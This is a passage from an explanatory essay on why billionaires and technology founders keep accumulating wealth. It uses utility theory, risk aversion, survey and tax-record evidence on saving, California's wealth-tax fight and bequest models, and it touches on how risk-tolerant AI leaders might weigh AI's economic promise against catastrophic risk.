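# Why the Very Rich Keep Accumulating Wealth, and Whether Technology Founders Are Selected for Ambition That Does Not Stop

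## What it means to have enough

Billionaires usually hold most of their wealth as shares in companies, and it earns a return. At 5% a year after inflation, a $10 billion fortune earns $500 million, so its owner would have to spend about $1.4 million a day to stop it from growing. Hardly anyone can find that much to buy. Yet many people this rich keep working, start new companies and risk a large part of what they own to gain more.

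Giving does not use up the surplus either. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how people might use vast future wealth, estimates that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield roughly $800 billion a year at the same 5%. It estimates that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that yield.

Why very rich people want more wealth affects whether they would accept a guaranteed share of future wealth instead of gambling on getting much more or losing. Their choice depends on how much the extra wealth is worth to them, which economists call utility.

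### Utility and the next dollar

Utility is a number that stands for how well an outcome serves what a person wants, whether that is a warm house or a city on Mars. Marginal utility is the extra utility a person gets from one more unit of money or resources, and it usually falls as people get richer. A family living on $20,000 a year spends the next $1,000 on rent or the dentist, while a family living on $2 million may not notice it.

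Relative risk aversion, written γ (gamma), is a number for how fast marginal utility falls as wealth grows. The standard formula for utility is

u(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln w when γ = 1,

where w is wealth and ln is the natural logarithm, which steps in because the fraction would otherwise divide by zero. Under this formula the next dollar is worth 1/w^γ. With γ = 0 it is worth the same to everybody, rich or poor. With γ = 1, doubling a person's wealth halves the value of their next dollar, and with γ = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter.

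The same curve also determines how a person responds to risk. Suppose someone with $10 billion faces a fair coin flip to win or lose $5 billion. The flip leaves their wealth unchanged on average, so a person with γ = 0 is indifferent to it. For a person with γ = 1, losing $5 billion matters more than winning $5 billion, so the flip is only as good as having $8.7 billion for certain. For a person with γ = 2, it is only as good as having $7.5 billion.

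The economist Charles Jones emphasizes in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1, so even infinite consumption would be worth only a finite amount. At γ = 2, for example, the formula becomes −1/w, which approaches zero as w grows but never reaches it. The minus sign doesn't matter, since only differences between outcomes affect a choice. When γ is 1 or below, there is no ceiling. At γ = 1, each tenfold increase adds the same amount of utility, whether it takes the person from $1 million to $10 million or from $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

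*Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) pooled 1,021 estimates of γ from 92 studies. After correcting for the tendency to publish larger estimates more readily, it found a mean of about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. These means put the average person at or above the value where the ceiling appears. But the studies infer γ from spending data, separately from people's willingness to shift spending between now and later, and such data are probably not very informative about someone whose spending stopped depending on their wealth long ago.

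### Satiable and non-satiating aims

Most people want several different things, and describing a person with a single γ combines these into one smooth appetite. It helps to consider each aim separately. An aim is satiable if a large but finite amount of resources can meet it almost completely, as with good medical care for one's family. An aim is non-satiating if more resources keep serving it at every scale the person could reach. Lifting as many households as possible out of poverty is non-satiating, at least until no poor households remain.

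An aim that no amount of wealth would satisfy can still be a mild one. For a person with γ = 1, more wealth always helps, but each extra dollar helps less than the last, and that person can be quite careful with what they have.

Forethought accepts as a rule of thumb that selfish aims are satiable and altruistic ones are not, since people run out of useful things to buy for themselves sooner than they run out of people to help. But exceptions are easy to construct. A person could want two thousand years of bliss twice as much as one thousand, collect galaxies the way others collect coins, or want more monumental works of art than a rival has. The desire to stay ahead of a rival has no natural end as long as the rival keeps building.

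The essay also argues that as people get richer, most of their resources will go to whichever of their preferences has returns that diminish most slowly. This seems right, and it matters for judging the very rich. Their desire for comfort is satisfied early, and after that another billion may only make a difference to an aim that was always a minor one.

### Resource-satiable values and the gains from AI

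The distinction between satiable and non-satiating aims resembles one made in work on AI policy. In their chapter *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask what good policy would look like if machines far exceeded human abilities and the economy grew many times over. They write that a small fraction of output would then be enough "to nearly max out many values that have diminishing returns in resources", which they call resource-satiable values.

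Their example is a basic income. If the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings, 5% of output would pay every person alive $40,000 a year, with excellent healthcare and other goods on top. Foreign aid works the same way. A poor state that gives 0.1% of its output achieves little more than one that gives nothing. But 0.1% from an extremely rich state might give everyone on Earth a good life, so the difference between nothing and 0.1% would matter far more than the difference between 0.1% and 10%.

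They derive from this a principle called epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. Raising the general level of generosity may matter most today, but in a world of vast plenty it would matter most to make sure that generosity does not end up at zero. The principle covers only values that have at least a little support and no direct opposition, and that compete with more popular values only for resources. It does not apply if one group wants a rival religion to disappear, because no amount of growth will settle that conflict.

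Bostrom and colleagues give three reasons to favour such a future. Many people alive today would rank it higher, especially those who currently lack the resources to satisfy modest wants. It would also be a sensible hedge for powerful actors who are unsure which moral claims are true, since honouring several of them would take almost no resources. And anyone who feels some duty to be generous has reason to secure at least this much.

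The chapter also makes a separate argument about risk. Nobody knows who will build such machines, or where. For most actors, the value of extra wealth falls quickly as they get richer, so most would gain from an arrangement, similar to insurance, that spreads the winnings. The chapter suggests that the same holds for power, since most people would rather be sure of control over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none.

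All of this applies to most actors, but according to a footnote in the chapter, some will "gamble big", and the argument from insurance fails for them. Suppose two parties could each take a guaranteed half of some enormous future wealth, or fight over it, with the winner taking everything. A party that would be satisfied with 1% has no reason to fight, even with a 60% chance of winning. But a party that values every unit equally would fight at those odds, because a 60% chance of everything is worth more to it than a guaranteed half. So it matters a great deal whether the people in a position to win are typical.

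### A sure $10 billion or a chance at $10 trillion

The same comparison works for one person choosing between sums of money. Suppose a founder can take a certain $10 billion or a gamble that pays $10 trillion with probability p and $1 billion otherwise. How high must p be before the gamble is the better choice?

The founder should gamble when the average utility of the gamble exceeds the utility of the sure sum:

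p × u($10 trillion) + (1 − p) × u($1 billion) > u($10 billion).

Rearranging gives

p > [u($10 billion) − u($1 billion)] / [u($10 trillion) − u($1 billion)].

The numerator of the fraction is how much better the sure offer is than losing, and the denominator is how much better winning is than losing. In billions, the sure offer is 10, winning is 10,000 and losing is 1.

With γ = 0, utility is just wealth, so the founder accepts the bet if p exceeds (10 − 1)/(10,000 − 1) = 9/9,999, or about 0.09%, slightly less than one in a thousand.

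With γ = 1, utility is the logarithm of wealth, so the fraction is (ln 10 − ln 1)/(ln 10,000 − ln 1) = 2.303/9.210, or 25%.

With γ = 2, utility is −1/w, and the fraction is (−1/10 + 1)/(−1/10,000 + 1) = 0.9/0.9999, or about 90%.

Changing the stakes shows what is driving these numbers.

| γ | Win $10 trillion or keep $1 billion | Win $1,000 trillion or keep $1 billion | Win $10 trillion or keep $100 million |
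|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 0.0009% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 25% | 17% | 40% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 99% |

If the prize becomes a hundred times larger, a founder with γ = 0 will accept roughly a hundredth of the chance of winning it. The same increase barely affects a founder with γ = 2, whose utility is already close to its upper limit. That founder's decision depends mainly on how much would be left after a loss.

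These figures may not fit a real person, because the formula depends only on the ratios between the sums. It gives the same thresholds for a choice between $10,000 for certain and a gamble on $10 million or $1,000, but few people's wants follow the same pattern at both scales.

The second is that people have more than one aim. Suppose a founder assigns 100 points to a comfortable and secure life, which $1 billion already provides in full, and 1 point to every billion that goes to some cause. The sure offer is then worth 110 points, winning is worth 10,100 and losing is worth 101, so the founder should gamble whenever p exceeds 9/9,999, the same threshold as for γ = 0. Comfort adds the same 100 points to every outcome, so the decision depends only on the weaker aim, which more money always advances.

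People whose goal can be satisfied may also gamble if a sure offer is too small to achieve it. Suppose a founder wants only to complete a project that costs $100 billion, and a half-finished version would be worthless. A sure $10 billion would be no use to this founder, who should turn it down for any chance at $100 billion. The same founder should accept a sure $100 billion.

### Wanting, risking and taking

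Wanting more wealth, being willing to risk what one has for it, and being willing to take it from others are different things, though discussions of very rich people often treat them as one. The earlier calculation shows the difference between the first two. All three founders would rather have $10 trillion than $10 billion, but one of them would not risk the $10 billion unless the chance of getting the $10 trillion were at least nine in ten.

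Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, explained publicly why he kept trying to make more money. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, he said that he was not much of a consumer and that his trading firm, Alameda, was already successful when he considered starting FTX. He put the chance that the exchange would be at all successful at 20%, and he was the most optimistic person in the company. He went ahead because a 20% chance of making a very large sum was still worth a lot. His stated purpose was to give the money away, and he saw "no reason to stop at just doing well".

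Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bankman-Fried, at first presented taking such large risks in order to give more as entirely rational, but later took this back. A person who plans to donate might have to choose between a sure $1 billion and a 10% chance of $15 billion, which is worth $1.5 billion on average. In *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, Wiblin (2022) leaned toward the sure sum. In the neglected fields that Bankman-Fried cared about most, $15 billion would at least double the money available, and the last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first. Wiblin would gamble if the choice were between $1 million and a 10% chance of $15 million, because $15 million is too little to make further grants in those fields much less useful. One reader objected that good uses for the larger sum did exist. Their dispute is about what the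 money can buy, and it shows that the good a donor does can grow almost in proportion to the amount given when the sums are in the millions, but much more slowly when they are in the billions.

Willingness to take from others is separate from risk tolerance, since someone with γ = 0 may be scrupulously honest and a cautious person may steal when it looks safe. By the time of Wiblin's correction, news reports were alleging that FTX had put other people's money into risky investments, and Wiblin treated this as a wrong separate from the question of how much risk a donor should bear. Longterm Wiki's *Contemporary Utilitarians* notes that Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud. No one could have predicted the fraud from γ, which describes how a person values their own outcomes and doesn't account for whose money is at stake.

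Some gambles fall in between because people who never agreed to them share the losses. Bostrom and colleagues mention a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still share the danger from it. Jones calculates how much of this danger a society should accept if AI brought 10% annual growth and a 1% annual chance of human extinction. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. In his simplest model, a society with γ = 1 should run the technology for 40 years, which makes everyone 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. With γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, neither society should start.

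But society may not make this choice. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make it, and that these people seem exceptionally tolerant of AI's risks. Their evidence is thin, as it consists of these people's public appearances and careers. Jones is more guarded, and in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, he says only what would follow if AI entrepreneurs were more tolerant of risk than the average person.

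### Four explanations, and selection

Someone who has every comfort might still want more wealth for several reasons. They may be saving to leave what economists call a luxury bequest, an inheritance that people begin to care about leaving only once they are rich. They may have a direct taste for wealth, valuing holding it, or outranking others by it, apart from what it buys. They may want to keep control of a company, and their fortune may simply be the shares that give them that control. Or they may have a mission that could use far more money than they have.

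Selection changes the mix of people in a group by letting some types through more often than others, without changing any individual. If founders with aims that can never be fully satisfied are more likely to keep going when a buyer offers them a fortune, they will make up a larger share of the founders who remain at the top than of those who started out.

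## First step: separate a growing fortune from a wish for more

The world's billionaires have never been richer or more numerous. UBS's *Billionaire Ambitions Report 2026* (2026) counts 3,302, with a combined $19.7 trillion, nearly 25% more than a year earlier. UBS is a bank that sells services to billionaires, so its remarks about their wish to leave a lasting legacy deserve some caution, though it has less reason to get the count wrong.

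Newcomers account for part of the increase in total wealth. The number of billionaires grew by 13%, so the average fortune rose by only about 10%, from $5.4 billion to $6 billion. Of the net increase of 383 people, 141 hold fortunes that began in an earlier generation, and some presumably became billionaires because a parent died.

### The cost of standing still

At a 5% return after inflation, the owner of a $100 billion fortune would have to spend $5 billion a year, or about $13.7 million a day, to keep it from growing. If they spent nothing, it would double in about 14 years. Buying houses or paintings may not reduce the fortune much, because anything that keeps its value is still wealth.

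Taxes and gifts slightly reduce what an owner must spend to keep a fortune from growing. In *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025) matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns. In 2018–20 this group paid about 0.6% of its wealth a year in individual income taxes and gave another 0.6% to charity. Subtracting both from a 5% return leaves 3.8%, so the owner of $100 billion would still have to spend $10.4 million a day.

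Recent returns have been far above 5% for some founders. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) uses stock-market filings to track the wealth of Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. From the start of 2019 to the end of 2025, their combined wealth rose by $723 billion, to 6.5 times its starting value. To keep it from growing, the four would have had to spend or give away about $280 million a day. They realised $11.8 billion in taxable gains by selling shares, or 1.6% of the increase.

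### What counts as saving

If rich people save a larger share of their income than others do, they may want wealth for something besides ordinary spending. But one year's income is a poor guide to who is rich. A shopkeeper who has an unusually good year will save much of that income for worse years, so people with high incomes this year look thrifty even if everyone saves the same share over a lifetime.

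Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, got around this by using education, consumption, and earnings in earlier and later years as signs of lasting income in three American household surveys. Estimated saving rates ran from zero in the bottom fifth of households to more than 25% of income in the top fifth. They also found little evidence that old people spend down their wealth. This is good evidence about the well-off, but the top fifth in one of the surveys had an average income of about $79,000 in the late 1980s, far below a billionaire's.

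Norwegian records extend further up the wealth distribution and lead to a different conclusion. Norway taxes wealth, so its tax office has records of what nearly every household owns. *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng, Holm and colleagues, 2025) uses 33 million yearly observations from 2006 to 2015 and measures saving in two ways. Net saving is income minus consumption. Gross saving also includes gains and losses from changes in asset prices, so it equals the whole change in a household's net worth.

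The typical net saving rate, which leaves out gains from rising asset prices, was about 7% at almost every level of positive wealth. The gross rate, which includes those gains, climbed to about 50% for the richest 1%. Richer households owned more assets that rose in price and didn't sell them, which Fagereng and colleagues call "saving by holding". In their example, two people each earn $100,000 and put aside $10,000. One owns nothing else, and the other has $1 million in assets that rise by 2%. The first has saved 10% of their income. If the second person's $20,000 gain counts as both income and saving, they have saved $30,000 out of $120,000, or 25%.

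The standard utility formula can produce this pattern with the same γ for everyone. In the simplest model that Fagereng and colleagues give, asset prices stay constant and a household lives forever, earns a return r and discounts the future at a yearly rate ρ (rho), which measures its impatience. It then saves this share of its income:

(r − ρ)/(γr).

Wealth does not appear in the expression, so rich and poor save the same share. With r = 5%, ρ = 3% and γ = 2, the household saves 20% of its income, and a fortune that provides nearly all of that income grows by 1% a year without end. The owner of such a fortune can still be cautious and have utility with a ceiling. The same γ describes the founder who would not risk a sure $10 billion for $10 trillion unless the chance of winning was at least about 90%.

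The formula fits the very richest less well. It implies that someone with $100 billion would spend $4 billion a year, and hardly anyone spends that much. Balkir and colleagues leave consumption out of one of their calculations because they consider it negligible compared with the growth of these fortunes, and they write that saving rates at the top "tend towards 100%". They assume this rather than measure it, but the arithmetic makes the assumption fairly safe.

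Such low spending could mean that these people want more wealth, or equally that they have run out of things to buy. A person whose every want is met stops spending, and their fortune then grows faster than that of someone with expensive unmet wants.

The Norwegian study's estimates are also least certain for the richest people. Average net saving for the richest 1% is about 20% of income if it includes profits kept inside all the companies they own, but about −10% if it includes only profits kept inside unlisted companies they own directly. Norway's public pensions and free healthcare reduce the need to save, and housing makes up 45% of the net worth of its richest 1%, compared with 23% in the United States.

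American evidence suggests that active saving may play a larger role. In *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025) reexamine a Federal Reserve survey with direct measures of lifetime earnings and a broader definition of wealth. They suggest that recent studies may have overstated the case that the rich save more only through capital gains. Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich* describes related work by the economists Mian, Straub and Sufi, who found that the richest 1% of Americans save about as much money each year as flows into the country from abroad.

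Luck makes it harder to infer a wish for more from a growing fortune. Suppose 1,024 founders each have $10 million in their own company, and each year, by chance, half the companies double in value and the rest lose half their value. After ten years, on average one founder will have doubled every time and be worth $10.2 billion. That founder may want exactly what the other 1,023 want. In *Do the Rich Save Too Much?*, Reiter (2004) built a model of the American economy to explain why so much wealth sits at the very top. Two versions fitted well. One gave rich households very risky returns on their own businesses, and the other combined milder risk with a desire for wealth itself, which Christopher Carroll had proposed in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*. The two versions had such similar effects that Reiter could hardly tell them apart with economy-wide data.

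### Reasons to hold that need no appetite for more

A founder may be unable to sell. Private businesses made up 58% of the wealth of the 400 richest Americans in 2018–20, according to Balkir and colleagues, whose figure includes listed partnerships. Most of these businesses have no public market for their shares. Even in a listed company, selling a huge stake at once would push the price down. If the difficulty of selling were the main obstacle, founders should begin selling steadily once their companies list. But listed shares in their own companies make up 97% of the wealth of the four Californians, and Page and Brin sold no Alphabet stock at all in 2019, 2020 or 2023. Difficulty in selling is therefore a better explanation for why founders sell slowly than for why some sell nothing.

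Taxes give founders a stronger reason to wait before selling. The United States taxes a gain on shares only when the owner sells. If a founder's shares cost almost nothing and are now worth $1 billion, selling them would mean paying about $240 million in tax at the top federal rate of about 24%. If the founder dies still holding them, the law resets their purchase price for tax purposes to their value on that day, a rule called step-up in basis. The heirs can then sell for $1 billion and owe no income tax on the founder's gain, although the estate may owe estate tax.

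A founder who needs cash in the meantime can borrow against the shares, since a loan is not income. Tax lawyers call the whole plan "buy, borrow, die". The law professors Fox and Liscow cite Elon Musk, who borrowed $1 billion from his company SpaceX and another $500 million from banks, using appreciated stock as security.

If this explanation is right, rich people will hold on to shares that have risen a lot. If the tax is all that keeps them from spending their gains, they should also borrow heavily, but most of that borrowing is missing. Fox and Liscow (2026), in *The Rich's Real Tax Trick Isn't 'Buy, Borrow, Die'*, found that the richest 1% of Americans borrow only 1–2% of their economic income each year, while their unrealised gains are 20 to 40 times larger. In an abstract reposted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2025), they add that rich Americans consume less than their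 liquid income, and propose the name "buy, save, die". Among the four Californians, only Zuckerberg pledged shares as collateral, $3.1 billion worth in one year. So tax can explain why these people do not sell, but they don't seem to want to spend much more than they already do.

Fear of late-life costs is a more familiar reason to save, since nobody knows how long they will live or how much care they will need. Dynan and colleagues simulated a low-income and a high-income household with γ = 3. Without uncertainty, both saved 12.5% of their income while working. Uncertainty about earnings and medical bills raised this to 17% for the high-income household and 30% for the low-income one, because the same bill takes a larger share of a small budget. When they added a public guarantee of $10,000 a year in consumption, the low-income household saved nothing.

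So this fear should matter less as people get richer, and should hardly matter to a billionaire. Even care costing $10 million a year for 30 years would use up only 3% of a $10 billion fortune. If people save as a precaution, they should also draw on their savings once they are old. The high-income household in the simulation did so, but Dynan and colleagues found little sign of it in the survey data.

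Inertia is the simplest explanation. People leave their investments alone because changing them takes attention, and a fortune that nobody touches grows. If inertia is the reason, people should be as passive after a loss as after a gain, whereas someone who badly wanted a certain level of wealth would try to rebuild. Norwegian households were passive in both cases. They did not sell to spend their gains when prices rose, and they did not save more to make up for their losses when prices fell in 2008 and 2009. Inertia is harder to believe as an explanation for a billionaire with a full-time staff to manage the money, although the staff would still need instructions from the billionaire.

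### What billionaires did about California's wealth tax

A tax on wealth tests some of these explanations, since it makes holding wealth more expensive. In November 2026 California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, payable over five years. The vote was 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). Billionaires had also put a rival measure, Proposition 42, on the ballot (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). Proposition 42 passed narrowly and bans future state taxes on financial assets. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) lists Brin and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the large donors to the campaign, and reports that opponents of the tax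 outspent its supporters by ten to one.

The $378 million was less than 0.4% of the roughly $100 billion that supporters expected the tax to raise. For billionaires as a group, the campaign was worth its cost if it lowered the tax's chance of passing by even half a percentage point, whether they planned to keep their money or give it all away. Resisting a loss is also different from wanting a gain. A very cautious person, who would gladly take a guaranteed share over a gamble, might fight hardest to protect what they already have.

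Some billionaires left California before January 1, 2026, when anyone living there would have become subject to the proposed wealth tax. Its backers had published the final text only weeks earlier. *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax* (Munis, 2026) puts the number who left at six out of 214. Joshua Rauh and colleagues at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, calculated that the six took $536 billion with them, nearly 30% of the wealth the tax would have covered. They suspected that others had left quietly, and expected the tax to raise only $40 billion.

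Boll and colleagues doubt that all of these moves would have counted. California requires people to cut most of their personal and business ties before it treats them as having left, so a new house in Florida is not enough. Of the four richest founders, they think only Page could plausibly have shown that he left in time. If he and three less wealthy billionaires succeeded, the researchers' revenue estimate would fall from $104 billion to $89 billion. Saez advised the campaign for the tax without pay. CalTax, a taxpayers' group that opposed the measure, counted nine publicly identified departures by April in *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion* (2026).

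Six out of 214 is 2.8%. *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026) describes research by Young and colleagues which found that 2.4% of American millionaires move to another state in an ordinary year, compared with 2.9% of the whole population. The Californians who left were unusually rich, and they left within weeks rather than over a year. But most billionaires apparently stayed, perhaps because they expected the measure to fail.

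Longer-running taxes give firmer evidence. Boll and colleagues cite a study by Moretti and Wilson, who found that a state estate tax reduces by 35% the number of Forbes 400 members who die in that state. The Norwegian municipality of Bø cut its wealth tax rate from 0.85% to 0.35% in 2021. *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* also describes a study by Iacono and Smedsvik, who attribute about 79% of the resulting growth in local taxable wealth to people who moved. So some rich people will move to keep more of their money. Inertia does not explain this, and a wish to spend more themselves does not explain moving to avoid an estate tax, which is due only after death.

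### Doing nothing is also a choice

One objection to explanations that rely on passivity is that keeping a fortune is also a decision. A founder with good advisers decides every year whether to sell shares or give money away, so choosing to do neither may reveal what the founder wants.

How much a founder's investment choices reveal about risk aversion (γ) depends on the alternatives. Suppose a founder's entire fortune is in one company whose shares are equally likely to double or halve. Holding the shares is as good as having their full current value for certain if γ = 1, 80% of that value if γ = 2, and 69% if γ = 3. Selling everything and paying a 24% tax leaves 76%, so a founder with γ = 3 should sell and one with γ = 2 should hold. Without the tax, both should sell. Under these assumptions, a refusal to diversify shows only that γ is below about 2.3, which is true of many ordinary people.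 A founder who believes the company will do better than the market expects might hold even with a higher γ.

The reply is stronger for donations. An American who donates shares that have risen in value pays no tax on the gain and can usually deduct the gift from taxable income, up to a limit. Taxes therefore cannot explain why rich people keep shares they could donate. Between 2019 and 2025, the four Californian founders gave away $17.4 billion in stock, which was more than they sold but only 2.4% of what they gained.

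Still, a person can delay giving without wanting to own more. They may not have found a good use for the money, or they may plan to leave it to charity when they die. Someone who doesn't care whether they have $50 billion or $100 billion also has no particular reason to change the amount.

### Signs of active accumulation

Better evidence of a wish for more comes from actions that require a sacrifice and that passivity cannot explain. For example, an already rich founder who starts another company gives up years of leisure to do it. Bankman-Fried started FTX while his trading firm was already successful. But some people like the work and would do it for a salary. The terms they insist on are more informative, especially whether they fight for a large stake when a smaller one would still let them do the job.

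Putting safe money back at risk is another sign of wanting more, if the amount is large relative to the fortune. Nearly three-quarters of the 111 clients in UBS's survey plan to put more money into highly uncertain ventures over the next 15 years, but a person with $10 billion who loses 1% of it still has $9.9 billion. The evidence is much stronger when someone sells diversified investments, or borrows heavily, to make a single bet that could cost them most of what they have.

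A founder may also demand new shares as pay. Tax is a reason not to, because the United States taxes profits from executive stock options much like wages, but doesn't tax gains on shares the founder already owns until they are sold. Executive pay added little to the four Californians' fortunes. It totaled $2.3 billion over seven years, about 0.3% of their gains, and in the years when Page and Brin sold nothing, Alphabet paid each of them $1. A founder who already owns billions in stock and threatens to leave unless the board grants more plainly wants something, though new shares often carry votes as well as money.

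## Saving for heirs

Some founders may keep accumulating wealth for their children. Someone with $10 billion and nothing left to buy may care enough about future grandchildren and great-grandchildren to save almost everything. Economists have built two models of this idea, which differ in what the parent values.

### Caring about descendants or about the legacy

In the dynastic model, parents value their descendants' consumption much as they value their own. Barro (1974) used this model in *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?* to ask whether government borrowing makes people feel richer. If parents think this way, borrowing should not make them feel richer, because they will save any tax cut it funds for the children who must later repay the debt.

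The generation now alive chooses its spending to maximise

U(C₀) + βU(C₁) + β²U(C₂) + …

where C₀ is its own lifetime spending, C₁ is its children's, and so on. The number β (beta) is the weight it gives each generation relative to the one before. Whatever one generation doesn't spend earns a return and passes to the next, which adds its own earnings.

Suppose a parent has $10 million and values their only child's spending as much as their own. The child will earn $2 million. If interest and later generations are ignored, the parent should leave $4 million, so that each can spend $6 million. A child who will earn $10 million or more should get nothing. The model therefore predicts that parents leave more to their poorer children, and that people without children do not plan to leave anything.

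The model also predicts that the very rich spend a lot. With γ = 1 and no other earnings, each generation spends a share 1 − β of the family's wealth. At β = 0.9, a founder with $100 billion would spend $10 billion over a lifetime. Spending would fall to $1 billion only if β were 0.99, but then the founder would have to care about a descendant ten generations away about 90% as much as about themselves, which few people do.

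In the other model, the luxury bequest, parents value leaving the legacy itself. De Nardi (2004), in *Wealth Inequality and Intergenerational Links*, gives a parent who leaves a bequest b, after estate tax, this much utility:

φ(b) = φ₁(1 + b/φ₂)^(1−σ).

De Nardi (1999), an earlier version of the paper, explains the formula. If a child spends the average wage, which counts as 1, plus an inheritance b spread evenly over φ₂ periods, the child spends 1 + b/φ₂ in each period. Like γ, σ sets how fast extra spending loses value. φ₁ measures how much the parent cares. When σ is above 1, the bracketed term shrinks as the bequest grows, so φ₁ must be negative for utility to rise.

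The 1 inside the brackets makes the bequest a luxury. The child gets by without an inheritance, so the first dollar left to the child has only a limited value, and a parent with little money would rather spend it. The earlier version sets σ = 1.5, φ₁ = −9.5 and φ₂ = 8. Each period is five years, so the child spreads the money over 40 years. The first dollar of bequest is then worth 9.5 × 0.5/8 = 0.59, while a dollar of the parent's own spending is worth 1/c^1.5, where c is that spending. The two are equal when c is about 1.4, so a parent in the last five years of life makes no deliberate bequest until their own spending reaches about 1.4 times the average wage. Beyond that point, about 85 cents of every additional dollar goes to the heirs.

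### How much of the top the luxury bequest explains

De Nardi put this formula into a simulated American economy in which people face uncertain earnings and don't know when they will die. She then added the links between parents and children one at a time.

| Share of all wealth held by | Richest 1% | Richest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| American households in 1989 | 29% | 53% |
| Model with no bequest motive, estates split among everyone | 7% | 27% |
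| Model with no bequest motive, estates go to own children | 7% | 27% |
| Model with a bequest motive | 14% | 37% |
| Model with a bequest motive and partly inherited earning ability | 18% | 42% |

Accidental bequests, left by people who die sooner than they expected, don't make the richest households any richer in the model, because receiving one doesn't change how those households save. A wish to leave money doubles the share of wealth held by the richest 1%, since heirs who inherit a fortune also want to pass one on. In the full model, that share is still 11 percentage points below the real figure.

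This fit is weaker evidence for the motive than it looks, because De Nardi chose φ₁ so that a realistic share of the model's wealth would come from inheritance. Her result shows that a motive of that strength would produce many large estates, not that parents have one. The formula also fits billionaires badly. It predicts that a parent with $10 billion would spend about 15% of it, or $1.5 billion, in the last five years of life.

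### Do people with children save more?

If the rich save mainly for heirs, those with children should save more than those without, and they should name heirs as a reason for saving. They should also give money to their heirs early whenever this saves tax, because that leaves more for the family.

Carroll's *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* presents evidence on the first two points. In American surveys from 1992 and 1995, 5% of wealthy old people with children said they usually spent more than their income, and 23% said they had done so in the past year. Essentially none of those without children said either. The childless seemed, if anything, more reluctant to draw on their wealth. But only about a tenth of elderly couples are childless, so very few households in the surveys were both childless and rich. Some of the parents' spending may also have been gifts to their children.

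Carroll also used Auten and Joulfaian's published figures on Americans who died in 1982 and whose estates paid tax. Childless people and parents had almost the same average wealth, and parents had given slightly more to charity during their lives. This comparison is limited because it includes only people whose wealth exceeded the tax threshold. If having children made everyone save twice as much, more parents would cross that threshold, and the average among those above it might hardly change.

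How parents divide their estates is a better test of the dynastic model. Wilhelm, whose work Carroll cites, found that parents with several children divided their estates roughly equally in about 80% of cases, whatever the children earned. This is hard to reconcile with the dynastic model, in which parents weigh each child's consumption. It fits the luxury-bequest model well, since in De Nardi's formula the parent's utility depends on the size of the bequest and not on what the child already has.

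### What rich people say they save for

Federal Reserve researchers designing a 1995 survey brought together eight wealthy people, mostly in their fifties, to discuss why they saved. Nobody mentioned leaving a bequest during the three-hour discussion. The survey's 1992 round had asked households for their five most important reasons for saving. Of the 652 households in the richest 1%, 2% ranked leaving an inheritance first and 4% listed it among their five. Among all 3,254 households, the figures were 3% and 5%.

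These survey answers are strong evidence against heirs as the main motive, though people in their fifties may think about bequests less than 80-year-olds do. Laitner and Juster found that about half of the relatively well-off American retirees they studied planned to leave an estate. This need not contradict the earlier survey question, which was about why people save, because people can plan to leave money that they saved for other reasons.

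### Gifts that rich parents do not make

In the 1990s, an American couple could give each person $20,000 a year tax-free. A couple could therefore give three children, their spouses and six grandchildren a total of $240,000 a year, or $4.8 million over 20 years. Estate tax on the same money would have cost at least $1.8 million, because the lowest rate that applied was 37%. If the couple were rich enough and the money was for the family anyway, they could give it early without losing anything they needed.

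Poterba (2001), in *Estate and Gift Taxes and Incentives for Inter Vivos Giving*, found that families passed on much less through inter vivos gifts (gifts between living people) than they would have if every household likely to face the estate tax had tried to use them. Owners of private businesses gave less than equally wealthy people whose money was easier to move. So did people whose assets had risen a lot in value.

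The behaviour of people with large gains may be good tax planning. Suppose a founder has $1.4 billion and gifts and estates are both taxed at the current top federal rate of 40%. Gift tax applies only to what the child receives, so the founder can give $1 billion and pay $400 million in tax. If the founder waits until death, the tax applies to the whole $1.4 billion and the child gets $840 million. But if the gift consists of shares that cost the founder almost nothing, the child takes over that low purchase price for tax purposes, with the $400 million of gift tax added to it. Selling the shares would then cost about $140 million in income tax and leave about $860 million, barely more than the child would have got by waiting. If the founder also had to sell such shares to pay the gift tax, the child would end up with about $790 million. So giving founders' shares early saves tax mainly when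 the family intends to keep them.

Tax-free yearly gifts are also very small compared with a billion-dollar fortune, so Poterba's finding is more informative about people with $5 million than about people with $5 billion. Still, it suggests that many rich parents want to keep their money until they die.

### What changes when death is near

Kopczuk's *Bequest and Tax Planning* (2007) tested this by comparing rich Americans who died suddenly with those who had warning. Estate tax returns filed in 1977 recorded how long the last illness lasted. The main analysis covers married men with at least $120,000, which put them among roughly the richest 6% of people who died. About a fifth of the men died instantly.

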